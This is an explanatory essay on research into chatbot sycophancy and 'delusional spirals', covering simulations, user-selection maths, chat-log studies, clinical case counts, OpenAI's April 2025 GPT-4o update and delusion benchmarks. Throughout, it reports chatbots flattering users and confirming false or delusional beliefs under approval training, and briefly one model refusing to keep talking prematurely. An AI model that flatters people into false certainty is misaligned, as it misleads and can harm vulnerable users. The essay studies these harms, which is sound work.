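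Each round has four steps. First, the user states an opinion at random, with probability equal to her confidence in it, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it. Next, the chatbot chooses what to tell her. Finally, she updates her belief.

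In each round, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and otherwise impartial. When impartial, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. When sycophantic, it makes whichever claim, true or false, will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated. It never tries to steer her toward a particular belief, and would support the truth just as readily if she stated it.

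Chandra and colleagues started their users at even odds and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They call a user's growing confidence in the falsehood a delusional spiral, and they call the spiral catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99 percent. The term describes a number in a simulation, not a clinical delusion.

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Under the settings used, each fact raises or lowers the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she must hear twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones to pass 99 percent confidence in the false belief. Fewer than 1 percent of users would ever reach that point, however long they talked.

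Even a little sycophancy (π = 0.1) made catastrophic spirals significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. At π = 1, half of all users became certain of the falsehood and the other half became certain of the truth. Neither group had good reasons for its certainty, because a fully sycophantic chatbot gives users no information about the world. Which belief a user ended up with depended on the opinions she happened to state early on.

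To test whether agreement, rather than falsehood in general, caused the spirals, Chandra and colleagues tried a chatbot that made random claims at rate π instead of pleasing ones. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the pleasing chatbot did at every rate above zero. Random errors don't follow the user's opinions, so they don't build on one another.

They then forbade the chatbot to say anything false, though it could still choose which of its two true facts to mention. This reduced the number of spirals, but the rate was again significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the two facts supports her (1 − 0.6²). When she says they are saf, the chance is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²). It follows that even a completely sycophantic chatbot, if truthful, moves her towards the truth on average as long as she is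 less than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood. Above that level, she states the falsehood so often that the chatbot moves her away from the truth on average. If she starts from even odds, three more misleading facts than accurate ones are enough to take her past 71 percent.

All these users are rational only in a limited sense, because they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user is a more interesting test. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it does so (π), so she has to estimate π and the truth together. She did much better, and at high values of π she usually noticed that the chatbot kept agreeing with her, discounted what it told her and stayed near even odds. But spirals were still significantly more common than at baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, where the chatbot was honest often enough to be worth listening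 to. The truthful sycophant did more damage to informed users than the lying one, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

In this model, an informed user, who reasons correctly and is right about the ways evidence might reach her, can't often become 99 percent sure of something false. If she starts at even odds, this happens in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. For a naive user talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot, it happens in half of conversations. The paper's title is correct, but "even in ideal Bayesians" makes the danger to informed users sound larger than it is. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small rate is still serious when a billion people use chatbots. They also mention that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose long conversations the New York Times examined in 2025,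 both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

The paper attributes sycophancy to RLHF. Its mathematics, though, uses only the rate of sycophantic agreement, π, so the results would be identical if the agreement came from a script or from imitating novels. The paper puts π at roughly 50 to 70 percent for leading models, based on SycEval's questions about mathematics and medicine. That estimate may not hold for a conversation about the neighbours, let alone for GPT-J.

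Several later papers extend the model. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Gallacher lets the chatbot's sycophancy rise and fall with the user's satisfaction, and finds that sycophancy can then arise by itself and that spirals speed up. That version has an approval signal built in, so it describes Replika or Chai better than a base model. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) gives the user a larger role. The user's own biases and liking for flattery combine with the chatbot's sycophancy to create two stable beliefs, one of them delusional. These results follow from the models' assumptions and can't show how many people those assumptions fit.

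### Moving the selection to the user

The truthful sycophant looks at two facts and reports the one the user wants. A user with a retry button can make the same kind of selection herself. This illustration keeps the same probabilities but makes the chatbot impartial. The truth is H = 1, and a reply supports H = 1 with probability 0.6 if H = 1 and 0.4 if H = 0. The user prefers H = 0. She redraws until a reply supports H = 0, up to N draws, and accepts the last reply if none does. She then treats the reply she kept as if it were the only one.

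Her chance of ending up with a reply that favours the falsehood is 1 − 0.6^N. It is easiest to follow her belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because each reply then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Her average movement towards the falsehood in each round is

drift = 0.405 × (1 − 2 × 0.6^N)

Going from even odds to 99 percent confidence takes 4.60 units. The table's last column covers a different user, who redraws in the same way but accounts for the redrawing when she updates her belief.

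| Most draws per round (N) | Replies kept that favour the falsehood | Drift per round | Rounds to 99% | Drift if she allows for the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −0.081 | – | −0.081 |
| 2 | 64% | +0.114 | about 40 | −0.118 |
| 4 | 87% | +0.300 | about 15 | −0.112 |

A user who takes the chatbot's first reply drifts towards the truth, but if she can redraw once, she drifts away from it, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Starting out sceptical slows this drift but doesn't stop it. If she gives the falsehood only a 10 percent chance at first, she reaches 99 percent confidence in it after about 60 rounds instead of 40 at N = 2, and after about 23 instead of 15 at N = 4.

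The user in the illustration is worse off than one who talks to a truthful sycophant, even though both hear support for the falsehood 64 percent of the time when they want it. She always wants the same answer, whereas a user at even odds states the truth half the time, and the sycophant changes sides whenever its user does. More than nine in ten users like her would become more than 99 percent confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

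If the user redraws each reply at most once, her belief starts to drift away from the truth when she rejects about 42 percent of the replies she dislikes, or a quarter of all replies. Chai's users retried almost that often, though not necessarily because they disagreed with the reply.

The result depends much more on how often the chatbot supports the truth. If 90 percent of its replies did, she would have to be willing to draw as many as seven replies before she drifted toward the falsehood. If the chatbot always corrected the falsehood, she would have no reply that supported it to select. This is one way sycophancy and user selection add to each other, since a user needs fewer attempts when the model agrees more often.

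Even 60 percent is too high for a belief about the neighbours, since the chatbot knows nothing about them. Suppose its replies support the suspicion half the time, whether or not it is true, and the user still gives each reply the same weight as before. If she takes the first reply, her belief drifts with no overall trend. If she allows herself one redraw, its log-odds rise by about 0.2 per round, and the belief reaches 99 percent after roughly 23 rounds.

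The user in the last column escapes because she asks how likely she was to find a reply she liked. With two draws, that would happen 84 percent of the time if H = 0 and 64 percent of the time if H = 1. So finding one is only weak evidence for H = 0, worth 0.272 in log-odds. Two unwelcome replies in a row are much stronger evidence against it, worth −0.811. Since H = 1, her average movement is

0.64 × 0.272 − 0.36 × 0.811 = −0.118

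A user who redraws replies and remembers the ones she discards learns faster than a user who never redraws, because she has seen more replies. Redrawing therefore does harm only when she forgets the discarded replies.

### Whether people correct for their own choices

People were misleading themselves in a similar way long before chatbots. In an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, the experimenter told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most proposed sets that fitted the rule they had in mind. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fitted. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so every set based on that guess fitted too. The experimenter answered truthfully each time, and the participants grew surer of wrong rules.

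Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted this task to chatbots. They start from a theory in which the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot responds with an example of what one would expect to see if it were true. The user takes the example for independent evidence from the world. She can be misled even if she has no bias of her own, as long as she doesn't know where the example came from.

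A base model continuing a premise does nearly the same thing. If asked for another sign that the neighbours are keeping a record, it would supply something that neighbours keeping a record might do. Batista and Griffiths list pressure towards a coherent continuation as one possible source of the behaviour, along with RLHF, a tendency to read a request for help as a request for confirmation, and changes deep in the network when a user states an opinion.

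They prove that users in this position learn nothing as a group. With the probabilities used above, a user at even odds who states the falsehood gets a reply that favours it 60 percent of the time, and her confidence in it rises to 52 percent on average. Another user, also at even odds, states the truth, and her confidence in the falsehood falls to 48 percent. Their average stays at 50 percent, although there was evidence they could have learned from. But a user who keeps stating the falsehood drifts towards it by 0.081 per round, exactly as fast as an impartial chatbot would have moved her towards the truth, and she reaches 99 percent after about 57 rounds. If she also redraws once whenever she dislikes a reply, it takes about 17 rounds.

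Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people through Prolific and changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1-Chat then gave them another set of numbers and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The model was the same for every group, but its instructions differed.

When the chatbot drew its examples from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. When it followed its default behaviour, only 5.9 percent did, and participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were similar when the chatbot was told to supply examples that fitted each participant's guess, with 8.4 percent finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. Random examples lowered confidence by 56.8 points, which was mostly a good thing because they showed people that their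 guesses were wrong.

Another group used a chatbot that was instructed to flatter them but not told which numbers to show. In that group 11.8 percent found the rule, so they did no worse than people using the default chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have held people back more than the warmth did. This matters for the early chatbots because a model can choose examples that fit a premise without having learned to flatter anyone.

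The experiment used GPT-5.1, a preference-trained model, so we can't tell from its default behaviour what a base model would do. The task took about five minutes and involved even numbers, which people are unlikely to care deeply about. Examples chosen to contradict the participant's guess led to more discoveries than examples chosen to fit it, 14.1 percent against 8.4 percent. That difference could be due to chance, unlike the much larger gap between random examples and the default.

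Batista and Griffiths cite research on internet searches in which people typed phrases such as "caffeine health risks", got matching results, and neither noticed that the query was biased nor corrected for it. That suggests that many users wouldn't correct for their own choices and would behave like the one who drifts towards the falsehood. But redrawing a reply is more noticeable than wording a question, and someone who has just rejected one reply may discount the next a little. How much people discount would have to be measured, and it determines whether the selection at N = 2 moves them by +0.114 or −0.118 per round, or something in between.

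### Paranoia between two copies of a model

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played an employee who hadn't been invited to lunch and wondered whether the team was excluding him. How paranoid he was varied between conversations. The other played the chatbot and was told to adopt one of six manners, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Each conversation ran for ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

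Across 300 conversations, each speaker's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, even after controlling for how paranoid the other had already been. The coefficient was 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot, so the amplification ran in both directions.

But no person took part in the simulation. The same model played both user and chatbot, so if it tends to match the tone of the text it receives, the result will show influence in both directions whether or not people behave that way. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to be paranoid, and GPT-4o-mini had been through preference training. The simulation is good evidence that two speakers who each follow the context can push each other to escalate, but Dohnány and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that provides little evidence about human thinking.

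### Who moved whom in real conversations

The best evidence from real users comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, April 2026). Nineteen people donated chat logs containing 390,447 messages. Most of the donors came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which describes the same collection, found discussion of AI sentience in nine of the logs and new pseudoscientific theories in nine. Three people felt that someone was watching them.

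An AI classifier labelled messages as endorsing a delusion if they expressed apparent belief in something impossible or wildly implausible. The label does not diagnose the message's writer. The classifier applied it to 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots'.

Mehta and colleagues then asked what made another delusional message more likely. In their statistical model, each delusional message influences the messages after it, and this influence fades over time. The model includes four kinds of influence, since the user and the chatbot can each influence the other and themselves. Strength is the initial effect on the log-odds of a delusional message, and half-life is the number of turns it takes for that effect to fall by half. The last column gives the average effect once the influence of many messages has accumulated.

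| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker initial influence on users that lasted longer. The statistical model fitted the data far worse without the chatbots' influence on users. This counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed people whose beliefs would have developed the same way without them.

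The largest accumulated effect by far was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages had raised the odds of delusional content more than sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages had an effect that large in under 3 percent of user messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps spinning after the user sets it in motion.

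One would expect this from a model that continues the conversation it is given. Mehta and colleagues use "sycophancy" for the chatbot mirroring the user and the user taking encouragement from the chatbot. They treat the chatbot's consistency with its own past replies as separate, and a base model has that consistency because it learned to predict text in which speakers mostly stay in character. They also noticed that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real belief. A user who starts a story about a conscious machine may stop treating it as a story while the model continues to play its part.

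The size of the effect is uncertain. The method shows that earlier messages help predict later ones, but it doesn't prove that they caused them. Anything that persists through a conversation, such as its topic or instructions stored in the chatbot's memory, could look like the chatbot influencing itself. The classifier also used the three preceding messages to label each one, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. Its labels fairly often differed from those of human raters, who also disagreed with one another. All nineteen people had been through something bad enough to bring them to the study, so the figures don't describe ordinary users.

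These results are hard to apply to the early cases, mainly because most of the chats were with two preference-trained models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12 percent with GPT-5. Ten of the nineteen people mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and Mehta and colleagues couldn't tell what the other eight had used. Preference training may have strengthened or weakened the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies, and we can't tell which from logs of trained models alone.

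Researchers could test this without putting anyone at risk. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing chatbots by replaying real delusional conversations to them. Researchers could replay the same transcripts to a base model and to a preference-trained version of it, stop each transcript at a delusional reply, and count how often the next reply continues the delusion. They could also generate a few alternative replies at each turn and always keep the one that best fits the belief, to measure how user selection affects both models.

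## Did approval training make such cases more common or more severe?

Reports of chatbots strengthening delusions have multiplied since 2025, and nearly all involve preference-trained models. The worst outcomes also occurred in the early cases, in which Chail armed himself to kill and the Belgian man died. The change may be in how often chatbots do harm and how far they shift the beliefs of people who were not already in crisis, but both are hard to measure.

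### Counting the cases

Journalists made the first counts of cases. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 17 possible cases reported in the press, but caution that these are not clinically validated. The New York Times later counted nearly 50 mental-health crises in the United States tied to ChatGPT, nine of them involving hospital stays, according to IBTimes Singapore's *The Chatbot That Took Over a User's Life*. The newspaper also heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A forensic psychiatrist told it that she had assessed about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*.

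The Human Line Project, which supplied some of the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, gathers accounts from people who come forward. According to VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI*, Etienne Brisson started it after a relative's hospital stay, when he asked on Reddit whether others had seen anything similar. A tally built this way can show that many people feel harmed, but not what share of users they are or whether that share is growing.

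Clinical case reports are more reliable about each patient. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic and understood how language models work. (Pierre, a psychiatrist, is unconnected with the Belgian case.) After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but as she pressed on, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with medication.

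Ms. A was also taking a prescription stimulant, and other reports also describe possible causes besides the chatbot. The 13-year-old girl in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) had a fever and a week of total insomnia, and a chatbot's replies had suggested she had supernatural powers. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Such reports can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

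Health records come closest to giving a rate. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the matching notes. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013 percent of the total. This was a first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28, though 24 had received outpatient treatment before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

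A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that the team found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is about 0.07 percent, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it includes harms other than delusion, such as worsened eating disorders. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* emphasizes that a chatbot had eased loneliness in only 32 of the 54,000 patients, but by that reasoning the harm was negligible too. Staff don't write down everything a patient does on a phone, so both counts are probably too low.

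OpenAI has a much larger sample. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't separate people who would have been ill anyway from people whom the chatbot made worse. It is also a share of users in one week, so it measures something different from Bergson and colleagues' share of patients over three years, although they write that the two figures converge.

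### The April 2025 update

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, staff documented 24 after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month, compared with one every four months before. This increase doesn't establish that GPT-4o's sycophancy was to blame, because earlier models had also been through preference training and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. A better comparison comes from a single week in 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o and then reversed the change.

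According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

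A small example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the training adds the signals up:

total reward = primary signal + w × user feedback

Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback, which is multiplied by a weight w before being added. If w is 0.25, the flattering reply's total is half a point lower, and training makes flattery rarer. If w is 0.75, its total is half a point higher, and training makes flattery more common even though the primary signal penalizes it as much as before. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.

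The updated model reached all users on April 25. OpenAI found that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had judged this unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so the trial was in effect checking for something the training had already rewarded. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage.

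This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on approval training, because the model's training changed while the product and its users stayed much the same from one week to the next. OpenAI also acknowledged that users' votes probably made the chatbot more sycophantic, much as Replika had acknowledged about its upvotes. But the votes were one of several changes, and OpenAI says that each may have contributed. The version it restored had also learned from human preferences, so the comparison is between different amounts of approval training and doesn't include a model with none.

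OpenAI's account also includes no measure of harm, such as whether anyone became surer of a false belief, used ChatGPT more compulsively or needed treatment. A few days may have been too short for such effects to appear, given that the Belgian man talked to Eliza for six weeks. OpenAI could make at least a rough comparison by applying the method behind its 0.07 percent estimate to conversations from that week and the weeks on either side.

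The withdrawn update can't explain the best-known cases, because ordinary versions of ChatGPT had drawn these users in. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, began discussing pi with ChatGPT in May 2025, after the rollback. He came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Joe Ceccanti, an Oregon man who later died after leaping from an overpass, was already spending 12 to 20 hours a day with ChatGPT by early 2025, if IBTimes Singapore has the dates right.

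### What sycophancy does to users

Experiments can measure what OpenAI did not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half were assigned one that did not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, a 25 percent difference. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

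In a companion experiment, 804 people read one reply to an invented conflict in which most people would have judged the user to be wrong. The difference in how right they felt was about two points, twice the difference in the other experiment. One reason may be that people know more about their own quarrels and are harder to sway about them.

These experiments were randomised, so sycophancy caused the difference. But they compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't, so part of the difference may come from the second chatbot making people less certain. The results, like those of Chandra's mathematical model, don't depend on where the sycophancy came from. Feeling more justified after a quarrel with a friend is also very different from believing that a dead brother is waiting online. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, which is fair for small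 shifts in opinion, but the experiments provide little evidence about psychosis.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but being willing to return after one conversation is not dependence. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reward the replies that had made people more certain of themselves.

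### The same kind of training, different results

Three tests show that released models confirm delusions to different degrees, which suggests that preference training does not always push chatbots towards confirming them.

*The Psychogenic Machine* tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations. In each, the user's 12 messages progress from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion, and then towards acting on it. Another model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it let the delusion stand and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. The average score was 0.91.

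Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed, sleepless man who grows suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four raters judged when each model began to treat his messages as a possible sign of illness.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three tests, uses 589 stretches of real chat from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. It replays each stretch up to each of the user's messages and has a different model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the reply for behaviour such as endorsing the delusion.

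| Model | Average delusion score, 0 to 2 (*The Psychogenic Machine*) | First day it raised possible illness, out of 30 (Sterna and colleagues) | Delusional behaviour in replayed chats (Moore and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 22 | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 series | 0.42 (GPT-5) | 7 (GPT-5.1 Instant) | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | never | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | never | not tested |

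Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the test from *The Psychogenic Machine* and was among the worst in the test by Sterna and colleagues. Half of the scripts in the first test state the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and models handled those better than the disguised ones. The man in Sterna's script gets worse so gradually that no single message stands out. The tests also score different things, and Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

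OpenAI's models give the clearest sequence. In the replayed chats, GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32 percent of replies, GPT-4o in 50 percent and GPT-5.4 in 16 percent. All three had been through preference training, so what the training rewarded probably matters more than whether it took place. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to refine its training and standing instructions to steer models away from sycophancy (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The replays did not use ChatGPT's standing instructions, so the improvement probably comes from the models themselves. This suggests that preference training can reduce the harm as well as add to it, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from that training, because the models also differ in size and pretraining.

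Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size or release date. They tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Grok 4.20 still showed delusional behaviour in about 70 percent of replies. Models can also intervene too early. On the third day, Claude Haiku 4.5 told Sterna's simulated user to stop talking to it and seek professional help, which the researchers consider premature. GPT-5.1, by contrast, recognised that the user was unwell but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

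None of the three tests included a base model, so they can't show whether GPT-4o was worse than the same model would have been without preference training.

### Other things that changed

Much besides the training changed between the early cases and the recent ones, most obviously the number of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by June 2026, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Even if each user's risk had stayed the same, the number of cases would have nearly doubled.

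Current chatbots can also read hundreds of earlier messages, while the model in Replika's slides read only the last few. Moore and colleagues found that a longer history can make replies worse even when the model's training stays the same. When they put 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 percent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations has sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

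Replies have also become more fluent. Brooks's chatbot kept up a story about new mathematics well enough to convince a sceptical man who hadn't finished high school. The small model behind Replika could hardly have done that.

Press attention reveals cases that would otherwise stay hidden. A man in upstate New York, whom KIOS calls James, had spent $900 on equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and he realised what had happened to him only when he read about Brooks. Someone in his position in 2019 would have had no such article to read. Clinicians also read the news, which may make them more likely to notice and record cases. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in Danish records that mention harmful chatbot use, which could reflect more use, worse chatbots or more alert staff.

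Earlier cases would have been easy to miss. The Danish records begin two months before ChatGPT's release and the Vanderbilt records just after it, so neither gives a rate for Replika's first five years. The Danish search terms would also have missed a note that mentioned Replika only by name. Nobody knows how many people had experiences like Chail's without being arrested.

### Cause or content?

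Those who consider sycophancy the main cause argue that a chatbot, unlike any earlier technology, can help develop a user's delusion by responding to it. A television may feature in a delusion, but it can't answer questions about it. *An Echo Chamber of One* argues that preference training teaches models to agree, their human manner earns trust, and the user and chatbot then build up the belief together. Pierre and colleagues read Ms. A's chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped form her delusions.

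The opposing view is that technology mostly supplies the content of delusions that would have arisen anyway. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have drawn on the technology of their day for over a century. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. The Vanderbilt records offer some support for this view, since besides the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 who had worked AI into their delusions with no documented chatbot use. Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom, since a person who is becoming manic may stay up all night typing.

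Ms. A's history supports both sides. Three months after her recovery, she had stopped her antipsychotic drug, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. By then her ChatGPT account used GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions about her brother returned anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. That suggests she could become psychotic without a sycophantic chatbot, but GPT-4o had helped her form those delusions originally.

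Brooks's case is harder to explain as content alone. He says he had no history of mental illness, and his theory took shape in the conversation itself. He began to doubt it when the authorities ignored his warnings. He then asked Google's Gemini, which was also preference-trained, and he gave up the belief after it eventually told him that his discovery was impossible. A belief that someone gives up in response to contrary evidence doesn't fit the clinical definition of a delusion, but it is what one would expect if the first chatbot's agreement had been sustaining the belief.

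The two views may therefore each be right about different people. A chatbot may supply a theme and some encouragement to someone already becoming psychotic, while for someone like Brooks its agreement may have been the main cause. John Torous, a psychiatrist who helped devise the categories that Bergson and colleagues used, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that a chatbot could certainly trigger psychosis in a healthy person, but that this is very hard to prove, especially from media reports.

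Even if sycophancy is the main cause, approval training is responsible only for the sycophancy it added. OpenAI's update suggests that training on users' votes can increase sycophancy, and Cheng's experiments show that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves. Some approval training has therefore probably made reinforcement more common. No one has measured how many of the recent cases this accounts for.

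Better records would help answer this question. Researchers at UCSF (2026) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, which could show whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first. *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends that psychiatrists routinely take a "technological history". If psychiatrists recorded which model each patient used, and companies disclosed how many people used each one, researchers could compare psychosis rates between users of GPT-4o and users of its less sycophantic successors.
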